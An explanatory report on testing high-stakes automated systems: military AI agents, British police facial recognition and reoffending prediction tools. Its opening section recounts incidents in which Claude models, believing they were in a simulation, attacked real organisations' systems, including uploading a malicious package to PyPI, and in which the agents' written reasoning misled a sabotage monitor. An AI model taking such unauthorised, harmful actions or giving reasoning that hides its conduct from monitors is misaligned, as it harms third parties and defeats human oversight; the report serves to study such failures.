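Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told to attack a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. They had also been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the case that most concerned Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library, and 15 real systems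 installed it. In September the company reported a fourth incident and revised its explanation.

An agent's stated reasons are weak evidence of why it acted. Anthropic at first accepted the models' written reasoning, which described the targets as part of the exercise, and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. After further study, it concluded that the reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run with stronger clues that the internet was real, the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous.

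An agent's written reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 record through a monitoring system that uses another model to detect sabotage and recklessness. The system flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. An army that monitors agents through their explanations could miss the same kind of failure.

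A single good run can also be misleading. In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that a research model had stopped its attack after realising the target was real. When the company later replayed the run from that point, the model stopped only about 5.5% of the time. Judging steps in isolation can mislead as well. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same outputs one at a time without the earlier history, were much more likely to recognise a real system.

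Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed behaviour this severe. None of them had combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signs about whether the environment was real. The company has since built a simulated version of this situation, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs and two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. Whenever the newer models did so, they had correctly stated that the environment was fake. The test therefore cannot show what they would do if they mistook a real system for a fake one.

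In these incidents, believing that nothing was real seems to have made the agents more likely to act harmfully, whereas DeepSeek's model behaved more safely when it suspected a test. An army cannot assume that an agent will always behave better in tests than in use, or always worse.

Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use because it had removed the safeguards that come with its released models, and the tests instructed the models to attack. Proper isolation would have prevented these four incidents, but it does not remove the underlying problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that, in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on an internet connection that the testers had deliberately given it. Armed forces also train with realistic exercises and use agents to plan attacks, so an agent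 could mistake a real operation for an exercise.

### Which remedies are ready?

Measuring run-to-run variation is the most practical remedy today. Testers run the same task many times with the same model, tools and starting memory, and record every step. They can then define a normal range and check whether later behaviour falls outside it. The range applies only to the memory they started with, so they should repeat the runs with memories built up over days or weeks. They also need to examine individual tasks, because a steady average can hide large variation on a few of them.

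Software can already enforce simple rules while an agent runs. Like a drone's safety monitor, a checking program between the agent and its tools blocks forbidden actions, such as sending an order without a recorded approval. Engineers have languages for writing such rules, but researchers have tested these checks in only a narrow range of conditions. An instruction such as "Do not leave the main attack exposed" is much harder to turn into a precise rule. The checker would also let through a misleading summary, because writing one breaks no rule about tools.

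Bounded missions are well developed for automated cars, whose makers specify the roads, weather and speeds for which they have tested a vehicle. An army could approve an agent in the same way, for example only for tracking ships in peacetime. The limits of a wartime mission are harder to describe because the enemy tries to change the conditions. Richard and colleagues found no method for military command comparable to the one used for cars.

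Approval normally lasts until someone declares a change. If the evidence behind it expired, approval would instead end on a set date or after a trigger, such as a new model, an added tool or a measured shift in behaviour. To measure that shift, the army could keep a frozen copy of the approved system, feed it a sample of live inputs and compare its answers with those of the system in service. Medicine, aviation and nuclear power offer examples of how to manage approved systems that change. For agents, there is no agreed threshold for retesting, because nobody knows how much change should trigger it.

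Expiring evidence also conflicts with the Pentagon's January strategy, which requires adopting leading AI models within 30 days of release. Each new model would put the old evidence in doubt. Kane and Chaudhry call the traditional "test now, deploy forever" approach obsolete for models that keep changing. They add that a presidential memorandum in June made assurance a priority but did not put an office in charge of it or direct money to it. An expiry date has little effect unless someone has the authority to withdraw the system once that date passes.

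Staged fielding means giving an agent more responsibility as evidence from real use accumulates. Agent Network could begin by producing options that nobody acts on, while human staff do the same work independently. Commanders could compare the results before letting the agents influence low-risk decisions, and later more serious ones. This requires no new technology and provides evidence that a simulation cannot. The Pentagon would still need to set criteria for each stage, and months of peacetime use would give only limited evidence of how the agents would perform against an enemy that jams sensors and plants false reports.

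## What does an adequate test of police facial recognition look like?

An adequate test measures how often the software finds the right person and how often it picks out a stranger. It reports both figures for each demographic group, at the setting the police use. It should also use pictures as poor as the ones police work with, and include the officers who will judge the results. Britain has published careful laboratory measurements of several systems, but most of the pictures were clear and no officers took part.

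### How a face search works

Facial recognition software finds a face in a picture and turns it into a template, a list of numbers that describes the face. Two pictures of the same person should produce similar templates. The software calculates a similarity score for two templates and reports a possible match if the score is above a chosen threshold. Each product has its own scale, so a threshold of 0.8 on one system is not equivalent to 0.8 on another.

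British police use facial recognition in three ways, according to a government factsheet, *Police use of facial recognition* (2025). In a retrospective search, they take a picture of someone they want to identify, perhaps from a CCTV or doorbell camera, and compare this "probe image" with a database of photographs to get a list of candidates. In live use, cameras scan people walking past and the software compares each face with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. When it produces an alert, an officer decides whether to stop the person. Officers can also use a phone app to photograph and identify someone in front of them.

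In April 2026, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using live facial recognition, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology research office. Every force can run retrospective searches on the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million photographs of people in custody.

When live facial recognition misidentifies a passer-by, they can often clear up the mistake on the spot by showing identification. A retrospective search can wrongly match someone whose old custody photograph looks like the suspect. That person may have been a hundred miles from the crime and may not know about the search until the police arrive.

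### Two error rates and one threshold

Britain's national measurement institute tested the Police National Database's search tool in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It used two standard measures:

- The true positive identification rate is the share of searches for people who are in the database that return the right person.
- The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people who are not in the database that return anyone at all.

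Raising the threshold makes the tool return fewer strangers but also find the right person less often. At a threshold of 0.7, it found the right person in 99.8% of searches, but it also returned a stranger in 32.6% of searches for people who were not in the database. At 0.9, it returned no strangers but missed the right person about 8% of the time. The best setting depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Police looking for a kidnapped child may accept a long list of wrong candidates, but police who intend to stop people in the street should not.

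### How many live alerts are right?

Suppose a live system scans 60,000 people, ten of whom are wanted and on the watchlist. If it detects 90% of the wanted people and gives one false alert for every 6,000 others, it will produce about nine correct alerts and ten false ones. Slightly more than half of the people it flags will be the wrong people, even though each passer-by who isn't wanted has only a 1-in-6,000 chance of being flagged. Both figures are correct, but a supplier will probably prefer to quote the second.

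These rates are close to those of a real product. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the software detected 89% of people on the watchlist. The estimated false alert rate was one in 5,700 with a watchlist of 18,000 photographs, at a threshold that some police deployments have used.

As with the missile launchers, the share of correct alerts depends on the base rate. If only one of the 60,000 people was wanted, about eleven alerts in twelve would be wrong. A longer watchlist also produces more false alerts, because it contains more people for a stranger to resemble. Cutting the list to a tenth of its size would leave about one false alert instead of ten, as long as the ten wanted people stayed on it.

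London's Metropolitan Police reported a much lower rate of false alerts from fixed cameras in Croydon. According to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*, the force counted one false alert among almost half a million faces. A rate of one in 5,700 would have produced nearly 90. A stricter threshold, a shorter watchlist or better software could explain the difference, but the force had not released its full evaluation when Statewatch wrote. A count of alerts also does not show how many wanted people walked past undetected. The Laboratory could measure this in its own test because it knew which of its volunteers had walked past the cameras.

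### The legal duty to check for bias

In *Bridges v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had used live facial recognition unlawfully. Ed Bridges, a campaigner from Cardiff, had objected to the police scanning his face in a shopping street and later at a protest. The court found that the force's rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras, and that the force had not properly assessed the effects on people's privacy.

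The court's reasoning on equality matters most for testing. Public bodies in Britain must consider how their work affects people of different races and sexes. South Wales Police had never tried to find out, directly or through an independent test, whether its software had an unacceptable bias. The court found that the force had not taken reasonable steps to check, though it did not find that the software was biased.

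The force argued that an officer looked at every alert before anyone acted. The court did not accept this as a substitute for checking the software, partly because people also make mistakes when they identify faces. The supplier had refused to reveal details of its training data, citing commercial confidentiality. The judges understood why, but said this did not release the police from their duty.

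The force had figures on the sex and race of people who triggered alerts. But it had deleted the data on everyone else who walked past, as privacy required, so nobody could work out whether the false alert rate was higher for one group than another. To check for bias, a force therefore needs a separate test with volunteers whose identities and demographic groups the testers know.

### Testing the Police National Database

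The Metropolitan Police collected data for such a test in 2022. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, used the data to test the system used by the Metropolitan and South Wales forces. According to a police summary, *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*, the live system showed no significant difference between demographic groups at some settings, and retrospective searches showed no demographic variation.

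The Police National Database uses different software, made by Cognitec. In winter 2023, more than three years after *Bridges*, the Home Office commissioned an independent test of it. The Laboratory mixed photographs of 401 volunteers, who were actors, extras and police cadets, into about 180,000 real custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. It ran 3,513 searches with the volunteer's photograph in the database and 3,914 without it.

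With no threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, and accuracy was almost identical for every group. A test that stopped there would have found no bias. The differences appeared when the volunteer was missing from the database:

| Threshold | Right person found | Stranger returned: everyone | White people | Asian people | Black people | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
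| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At 0.8, about one in ten searches with a picture of a Black woman who was not in the database returned someone else, while no such search for a white man did. The rate for Black men was 0.4%, so the average for Black people does not show the large difference between women and men. The rate was 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those over 41.

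The government's *Summary* (2025) of the test reports that, at the threshold police use, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches. It does not give that threshold, but the Laboratory's results reach 99% only at about 0.8 or lower, where the differences between groups are large. The *Summary* describes the bias as affecting "a limited set of circumstances". The bias appears in searches for people who are not in the database, and police cannot know beforehand which searches those are.

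The people in the probe images also affect who gets wrongly suspected, since most candidates belong to the same demographic group as the person in the picture. The Laboratory calculated that if the probe images had the same demographic mix as people under arrest, Black women would make up 9% of the wrong top candidates at a threshold of 0.7, although they account for about 1% of arrests in the figures it used. White men would make up 29%, compared with 69% of arrests. The Laboratory noted that the choice of probe images can affect the demographic balance of wrong candidates more than the algorithm's bias does.

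Ministers first learned of the bias in October 2024, according to a government statement in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The data protection regulator, the ICO, found out only in late November 2025. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) describes the failure to tell it sooner as "disappointing". The government published the results on 4 December.

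Police forces had meanwhile lobbied successfully to keep using the biased system, according to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian. The forces had complained that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects.

The forces have a reasonable argument against raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9, but it depends on operators reliably dismissing wrong candidates, which the Laboratory did not test. The higher threshold would miss about 70 more people in every 1,000 searches for someone in the database, and prevent only 27 false results in every 1,000 searches for someone who is not. If a trained operator can dismiss a wrong candidate in a few minutes, missing a rapist may seem the worse mistake. The Home Office's guide, *Police use of facial recognition*, includes the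 case of a man whom police identified from a 14-year-old custody photograph after he tried to attack a woman leaving a bus.

### When "no significant difference" proves little

A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one as large. If a small test finds no significant difference, there may be none, or the test may have recorded too few errors to detect it. At a threshold of 0.8, the differences in false positive rates between groups were clear. At 0.85, the Laboratory observed rates of 1.2% for Black women and zero for white people, but considered the differences too small to assess as significant.

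Raising the threshold can also shift the unfairness from false positives to missed matches. At 0.9 there were no false positives for any group, but the software found 98% of Asian people who were in the database, 91% of white people and 87% of Black people. Those differences were significant, and a test of false positives alone would not have detected them.

The National Physical Laboratory's later test of Corsight's live system shows that a reassuring result can rest on little evidence. Volunteers walked past cameras in London and Cardiff about ten times each, and the software compared their faces with 180,000 custody photographs. At a threshold of 55, the Laboratory found no significant difference between groups and judged the system equitable, but that setting produced only seven false alerts, from three people. Lowering the threshold to 50 produced 21 false alerts from ten people, none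 of them white, and the difference became significant.

The estimate of one false alert in 5,700 faces comes from the same seven alerts. Its standard error, a measure of how much chance could have affected it, is about three-quarters of the estimate. Having the same volunteers walk past more often would not make the estimate much more precise, because a volunteer who resembles someone on the watchlist will keep triggering alerts.

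The Laboratory counts a system as equitable if the differences it finds between groups are not statistically significant, which makes a small test easier to pass than a large one. It would be better to state beforehand what error rate would be unacceptable for any group, then recruit enough people to rule it out. National police guidance suggests that live systems should give fewer than one false alert per 1,000 faces in most situations. The Laboratory can test this for a watchlist of 18,000 by using a list ten times as long, which raises the limit to one in 100. By the same calculation as for military systems, showing that a system meets that limit takes 299 people from each group with no false alerts, but the Laboratory's test included only 60 Black women.

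It did use the guidance to judge the lower threshold. At a threshold of 50, the estimated rate for Black women was about one in 375 with a watchlist of 18,000, which fails the standard, and about one in 3,700 with a watchlist of 1,800, which passes. So anyone who claims that a system is fair needs to specify the watchlist size as well as the threshold.

A test result for one product is also weak evidence about another, or even about a different version of the same product. The Police National Database runs version 5.5 of Cognitec's software, while the current version is 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The company says its upgrades have greatly reduced the bias. Evaluators could check this by testing version 5.9 on the same volunteers.

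### Blurred pictures, huge databases and human judgement

The volunteers' eyes were about 200 pixels apart in the pictures used for the Laboratory's retrospective test, compared with 17 to 20 pixels in the image that led to the arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit. The test pictures included selfies and outdoor photographs, some with hats or sunglasses, but staff retook many of the blurred ones. The Laboratory warns that scores change with image quality, so police may need a different threshold for poor pictures. An investigator therefore cannot use its figures to judge how far to trust a match from a dark, grainy video.

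The photographs in the database can be poor too. BBC's *Custody photos 'too poor' for facial recognition software* reported that a Scottish review found a "sizeable proportion" of custody photographs from 2019 to 2024 unsuitable for face-matching software. But in the test, each volunteer's reference photograph was new and met the police standard.

Conditions matter in live use as well. Corsight's detection rate ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on another in Piccadilly Circus, a slightly larger gap than the one between demographic groups. Different volunteers attended on different days, which may explain part of the gap. All five days were bright and sunny, so the test did not measure performance in rain or low light.

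The Police National Database also holds about a hundred times as many photographs as the retrospective test used. At the same threshold, a false positive rate of 0.2% in the test could rise to something like 20% on the full database. The increase would differ between groups. White men made up a sixth of the test's custody photographs, but if the real database reflects arrests, they make up about two-thirds of it. A white man's probe image would then be compared with far more lookalikes than in the test. The gap in false positive rates between groups could therefore be narrower in real searches than in the laboratory, and only a test on the full database would show by how much.

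Police could build a more realistic test from old cases. They could collect CCTV stills of people identified by DNA, choosing cases solved without facial recognition so that the test did not favour faces the software matches easily. They could add stills of people known not to be in the database, then give both kinds to operators without telling them which was which. This would show how often operators approve a match to the wrong person, whether they do so more often for some groups, and whether the human check is as good as the forces assume.

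### What the inspectors found

In response to the Laboratory's results, the government asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine retrospective searches, including whether the bias had affected anyone. The inspectorate published its findings in November 2026. CaraComp, a company that sells face-comparison software, reports in its article *Facial recognition technology* (2026) that the inspectorate found officers had sometimes placed "excessive reliance on potential matches without carrying out sufficient checks".

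The main safeguard against false matches is human review. Official guidance treats a match as intelligence, not evidence, and requires a trained operator and an investigating officer to compare the faces, then look for other evidence before acting. If they always do this, a higher false positive rate for some groups matters much less. If some officers treat a possible match as an identification, they undermine the safeguard, and those groups will also face more wrongful suspicion.

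Police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. That percentage counts searches whether or not they returned the right person, so it is not a success rate. Suppose that half of 1,000 searches are for people in the database, and the software performs as it did in the laboratory at a threshold of 0.7. About 499 searches would return the right person and 163 would return only strangers. Police could then report possible matches in 66% of searches, even though about a quarter of those would not include the right person.

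The inspectors also found that forces did not always record their searches and had kept custody photographs that they should have deleted. The missing records make it hard to establish whether the bias has harmed anyone, because an investigator cannot trace a wrongful arrest back to an unrecorded search. People whose photographs should have been deleted remain exposed to false matches.

The ICO's audits of five police forces led to 107 recommendations, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reported that forces complied better in live use than in retrospective searches. Even so, Essex Police paused its live deployments over possible accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible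 police use* (2026).

### The government's plans

On 4 November 2026 the government promised a new law on facial recognition and similar technologies. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) describes powers and duties for police and other public bodies. A single independent watchdog would take over and extend the work of existing oversight bodies. The watchdog could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). Police could use facial recognition only when doing so was proportionate and intelligence-led, and a legally binding code would set detailed standards.

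The law would also require independent testing for bias by age, gender and race. How much this achieves will depend on details such as the threshold, the number of volunteers and the largest difference the rules allow. These details matter because a claim of no bias may hold only at particular settings. In 2025 the government's summary described a new algorithm for retrospective searches as one that police can use "at settings with no significant demographic variation". By November 2026 the Home Office was calling its new algorithm "highly accurate and without bias", without limiting the claim to particular settings. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested Idemia's algorithm for the new national matching service on the same set of volunteers, which means much of the uncertainty about poor pictures and small groups applies to it too.

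William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans. But in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asked who would decide whether each use of the technology is effective and acceptable, how national standards would emerge, and whether the watchdog would have enough resources. He had seen forces run live deployments in different ways. Parliament had not yet received the Police Reform Bill that is to contain the new law.

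Senior police figures support wider use of live facial recognition with safeguards. Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, said that it would catch many more criminals, but that officers must make the final decision and there must be independent oversight. The civil liberties group Liberty told the government's consultation that the safeguards introduced after *Bridges* were "at the very best insufficient", and that police had expanded their use of the technology without a dedicated law or real oversight. Big Brother Watch, a privacy group, has long campaigned for police to stop using live facial recognition. In June 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026), digital rights groups sent the Home Office a list of what they considered the minimum human rights protections.

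More accurate software would address only some of these objections. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching court orders or registration rules. Even if the software identified all 86 correctly, Parliament would still have to decide whether finding them justified scanning the crowd's faces.

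## How well are predictions of reoffending validated, and can they be fair?

Tools that predict reoffending do better than guessing, but they often rank people in the wrong order. Evaluators can check their predictions only against the crimes that police and courts record. When recorded reoffending differs between groups, no realistic tool can satisfy all the common measures of fairness at once. In the first randomised trial in a real court, giving judges a tool's scores did not make their decisions more accurate.

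### What the tools predict

A risk assessment tool estimates the chance that a person will do a particular thing within a set time, such as miss a court date or commit another offence within two years. American judges use these tools when deciding on bail, and British probation staff use them to plan how closely to supervise people. Most tools in use are fairly simple statistical formulas, according to *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026). Statisticians look through old records for facts that went with reoffending and give each one a weight. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), an American tool for bail decisions, uses nine factors with weights rounded to whole numbers.

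The general tool in England and Wales is the third version of the Offender Group Reconviction Scale (OGRS3). It estimates the chance of reoffending from facts that do not change during a sentence, such as sex, criminal record and age on entering the community. Other tools add answers from OASys, a long questionnaire that prison and probation staff fill in. Statewatch reports that officials use OASys to profile more than 1,300 people a day, and that its questions cover accommodation, employability, drug misuse and "attitudes". These answers improve the predictions, but losing a home can then raise a person's score.

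### Ranking people and getting the percentages right

In statistics, discrimination is a tool's ability to give higher scores to the people who go on to reoffend. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose four people have scores of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and the people with 40% and 80% reoffend. The reoffender has the higher score in three of the four possible pairings of a reoffender with a non-reoffender, so the AUC is 0.75.

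A tool is well calibrated if its predicted rates match the actual rates, so that about 30% of the people with a score of 30% reoffend. Halving all four scores in the example would leave the AUC at 0.75, because the order stays the same, but the predictions would be far too low. A probation office with time for only one extra visit mainly needs the ranking to be right, but a judge deciding whether one person's risk justifies custody also needs an accurate percentage.

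Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73 for six American bail tools. Studies of more than 500 people found AUCs of 0.57 to 0.75 for nine tools used in sentencing. Very few studies reported calibration.

The British government has published both measures for OGRS3. Craik, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Revalidation*, followed 81,258 people who began a community sentence or left prison under supervision in the second half of 2018. Over two years, OGRS3 scored 0.736 on a version of the AUC that allows for people who leave the study early. That means it put slightly more than a quarter of pairs in the wrong order. The technical appendix, Ministry of Justice's *Revalidation* (2024), gives the calibration for the 77,870 people with usable scores:

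| OGRS3 risk band | People | Predicted to reoffend | Did reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0–24%) | 17,567 | 14.2% | 13.5% |
| Medium (25–49%) | 19,093 | 37.2% | 32.3% |
| High (50–74%) | 23,041 | 62.5% | 56.2% |
| Very high (75–89%) | 14,909 | 81.7% | 78.9% |
| Prolific (90–100%) | 3,260 | 92.3% | 90.4% |
| Everyone | 77,870 | 50.3% | 46.5% |

The predictions were too high in every band, by up to six percentage points. Craik and colleagues still call the tool well calibrated overall, because they count a gap as negligible unless the odds of reoffending are at least 20% lower or 25% higher than predicted.

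Some of the error may come from the tool's age, since the ministry built OGRS3 on people from early 2002. The tool also does not account for how long someone has already gone without reoffending. Among people partway through supervision, it overestimated risk in the high band by 17 points. A newer version that corrects for this has existed since 2009, but the ministry never introduced it, citing a lack of resources.

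The same exercise found a more serious fault in a tool for men with a history of sexual offences. The tool predicted that 1.05% would commit another contact sexual offence within two years, but 2.16% did. The ministry then commissioned further work on the tool, which is a good reason to repeat these checks.

All the researchers worked for the ministry, and one of them, Philip Howard, helped to develop the tools. Kent, Fazel and colleagues (2026), in *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts*, found no evidence of an independent evaluation of OASys. They also note that studies often report inflated performance when an author has a financial interest in the tool. The ministry's researchers published unflattering results and had outside reviewers, but nobody outside the ministry appears to have repeated the work.

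### What the records leave out

Validation studies usually count rearrests or new convictions, because nobody has a record of every crime. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites FBI figures showing that American police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes. The data therefore miss some people who reoffend, and they include some people whom police arrested for something they did not do. The British study counted only offences that led to a conviction or caution, which excludes many mistaken arrests but misses even more crime.

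These gaps can make two groups appear to reoffend at different rates when they don't. Suppose 40% of offenders in each of two districts reoffend, but police catch three-quarters of them in one district and half in the other. The recorded reoffending rates will be 30% and 20%. A tool built on those records will give people in the first district higher scores, and it will appear well calibrated when tested against the same records. Missed court dates are a more reliable outcome because recording them depends less on where the police patrol.

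Evaluators cannot observe whether people held in custody would have reoffended if released. Assuming that they would have behaved like released people with the same score could be wrong, because a judge may have detained someone over a fact the tool does not use, such as a threat made in court.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe how Kleinberg and colleagues partly solved this problem in a 2018 study of bail. Courts had assigned cases to judges at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The behaviour of the extra defendants whom lenient judges released therefore indicated how some of those detained by strict judges would have behaved. This method cannot work for defendants whom even the most lenient judges detained, so the researchers tried different assumptions about them.

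Supervision creates a similar problem. If frequent home visits prevent a high-risk person from reoffending, the prediction will appear in the records as a false positive, even though it may have been right.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial tool that gives American defendants a risk score from 1 to 10. Its maker, Northpointe (now Equivant), keeps its workings secret. A defendant challenged this secrecy in *State v. Loomis*. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their criminal records over the next two years. It treated any score above 4 as high risk.

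ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black people because its errors differed by race. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have a high-risk score. White defendants who did reoffend were nearly twice as likely as Black defendants who did to have a low-risk score.

Northpointe replied that a high-risk score meant the same thing for both groups, because similar shares of the Black and white defendants with such a score had gone on to reoffend. Statisticians call this predictive parity. Other researchers found that the scores were also calibrated for both groups.

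Chouldechova's analysis of 6,150 of these defendants supports both sides' figures. In the records, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. The gap in false positive rates remained when she used the higher cut-off of 7, which some of ProPublica's critics preferred. It also remained after she adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants before this adjustment, and 1.7 times as high after it.

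### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova showed that the conflict follows from simple arithmetic. Take a group of N people, and call the base rate p, so that pN of them reoffend. If the tool misses a share FNR of the reoffenders (the false negative rate), it correctly flags (1 − FNR) × pN people. Call the share of all flags that are right PPV, for positive predictive value. There are then (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of people wrongly flagged, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

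FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose a tool finds 60% of the reoffenders in each of two groups, and 60% of its flags are right in each:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| Reoffenders correctly flagged | 300 | 180 |
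| All people flagged | 500 | 300 |
| People wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 = 17% |

Northpointe could call this tool fair because a flag is equally reliable in both groups, but ProPublica could call it unfair because people who will not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B.

Cutting the false positive rate in group A to 17% while keeping 60% of flags right would reduce the share of the group's reoffenders that the tool finds from 60% to 26%. In the Broward data, the same correction would have missed about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended. Alternatively, a tool could have equal error rates, finding 60% of reoffenders and wrongly flagging 17% of non-reoffenders in both groups. A flag would then be right 78% of the time in group A and 60% of the time in group B, so a judge would have to interpret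 it differently depending on the defendant's group.

The only ways out are equal base rates or extreme cases, such as a tool that never flags anyone wrongly.

### What the arithmetic means for fairness

A law or contract that requires an "unbiased" tool needs to name the measure of bias and the cut-off at which it applies. Otherwise a supplier can choose whichever measure the tool passes.

The right measure depends partly on what happens to the people who are flagged. If each flag in the example adds 12 months in custody, people who would not have reoffended serve an average of 4.8 extra months in group A and about two in group B. If a flag leads to help with housing instead, the same error rates give group A more help. Kent and colleagues argue that false positives may be acceptable when a tool is used to decide who gets extra protection from domestic abuse, but unacceptable when it is used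 to decide who stays in custody before trial. Durham police were open about which errors they preferred in HART, a tool they used from 2018 to 2021. Its designers accepted more "cautious errors", which overestimate a person's risk, to have fewer "dangerous errors", which underestimate it.

The arithmetic does not show that COMPAS is fair, or that the gap had to be as large as it was, since better predictions can reduce wrong flags in both groups. The base rates come from police and court records, so they do not show that Black defendants in Broward County really committed more new crimes. The arithmetic also does not justify removing the tool and leaving the decision to a judge, who faces the same conflict when predicting reoffending but usually records no scores for anyone to check.

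### Do tools predict better than judges?

Kent and colleagues cite an analysis of 31 studies that generally found tools more accurate than unstructured human judgement. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi consider the evidence mixed. In laboratory experiments, volunteers have sometimes matched the tools. Unlike judges, though, they usually saw a short, tidy list of relevant facts, and in the best-known experiment they also learned after each case whether they had been right.

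Using real bail decisions and an algorithm they had built, Kleinberg and colleagues found that judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. Judges seemed to pay too much attention to the current charge, and released high-risk people whose latest offence was minor. In simulations, the algorithm could have cut crime, measured mainly by missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without more people in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% without more crime.

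But Ben-Michael and colleagues found the opposite when they studied the PSA, a tool that courts use. Following its recommendations automatically would have produced more errors than judges made on their own, mostly by requiring cash bail from people who did not need it. The two studies tested different tools in different courts, so the success of a researcher's algorithm is no evidence that the simpler tool a county has bought works.

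### Do the scores change decisions?

A tool can improve judges' decisions only if it changes their minds in the right cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, 2024) reports the first randomised trial in a real court of whether a tool improves judges' decisions. The trial randomised whether a judge received the PSA's recommendation in each of 1,891 cases, and the judge made the final decision in all of them. Because the two groups of cases were otherwise alike, the researchers could compare how often judges made mistakes with and without the tool.

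Judges who received a recommendation followed it about 70% of the time, but their decisions on cash bail were no more accurate than those made without one. They may have agreed with the tool mainly in cases where they would have made the same decision anyway. The trial could also have missed a small effect. If the cases were split evenly between the two groups and the outcome occurred in about 30% of them, chance could produce a difference of about four percentage points.

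*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an early analysis of the same trial, found hints that the tool made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards men it rated as risky. Later analyses found no significant change in error rates for either sex or any racial group.

Weaker studies suggest modest benefits. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2019 analysis of 22 studies, most of which compared courts before and after they adopted a tool. Overall, the odds of imprisonment were 37% lower with a tool, and the odds of reoffending were 15% lower. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, since other reforms may have taken effect at the same time.

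Judges often override the tools, and some do it well. A study of 62 American bail judges found that a minority made better decisions than the algorithm would have. They were less likely to release people who faced violent charges or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. Less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although having one did little to predict misconduct. Virginia introduced a sentencing tool in 2003, and judges departed from its advice in ways that led to longer sentences for Black people. The tool's influence declined over time, so automation bias does not seem to have been the main problem.

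### What a validation requirement should specify

A requirement to use a "validated" tool achieves little if any published study will satisfy it. A court, police force or probation service should ask for evidence on these points:

- **The outcome.** The supplier should state which event the tool predicts and over what period, such as a conviction for a violent offence within two years. Moore, Gill and colleagues (2025), in *Concerning the Responsible Use of AI in the US Criminal Justice System*, point out that many American tools combine arrests for minor and serious offences, although judges have to weigh how dangerous a person is. They also want judges to see a probability instead of a label, because mock jurors greatly overestimate the risk that "high risk" stands for.
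- **The local population.** Policing and demographics vary, so a tool may be unbiased in one city and biased in another. COMPAS, whose developers tested it mainly on men, overestimated the risk for women.
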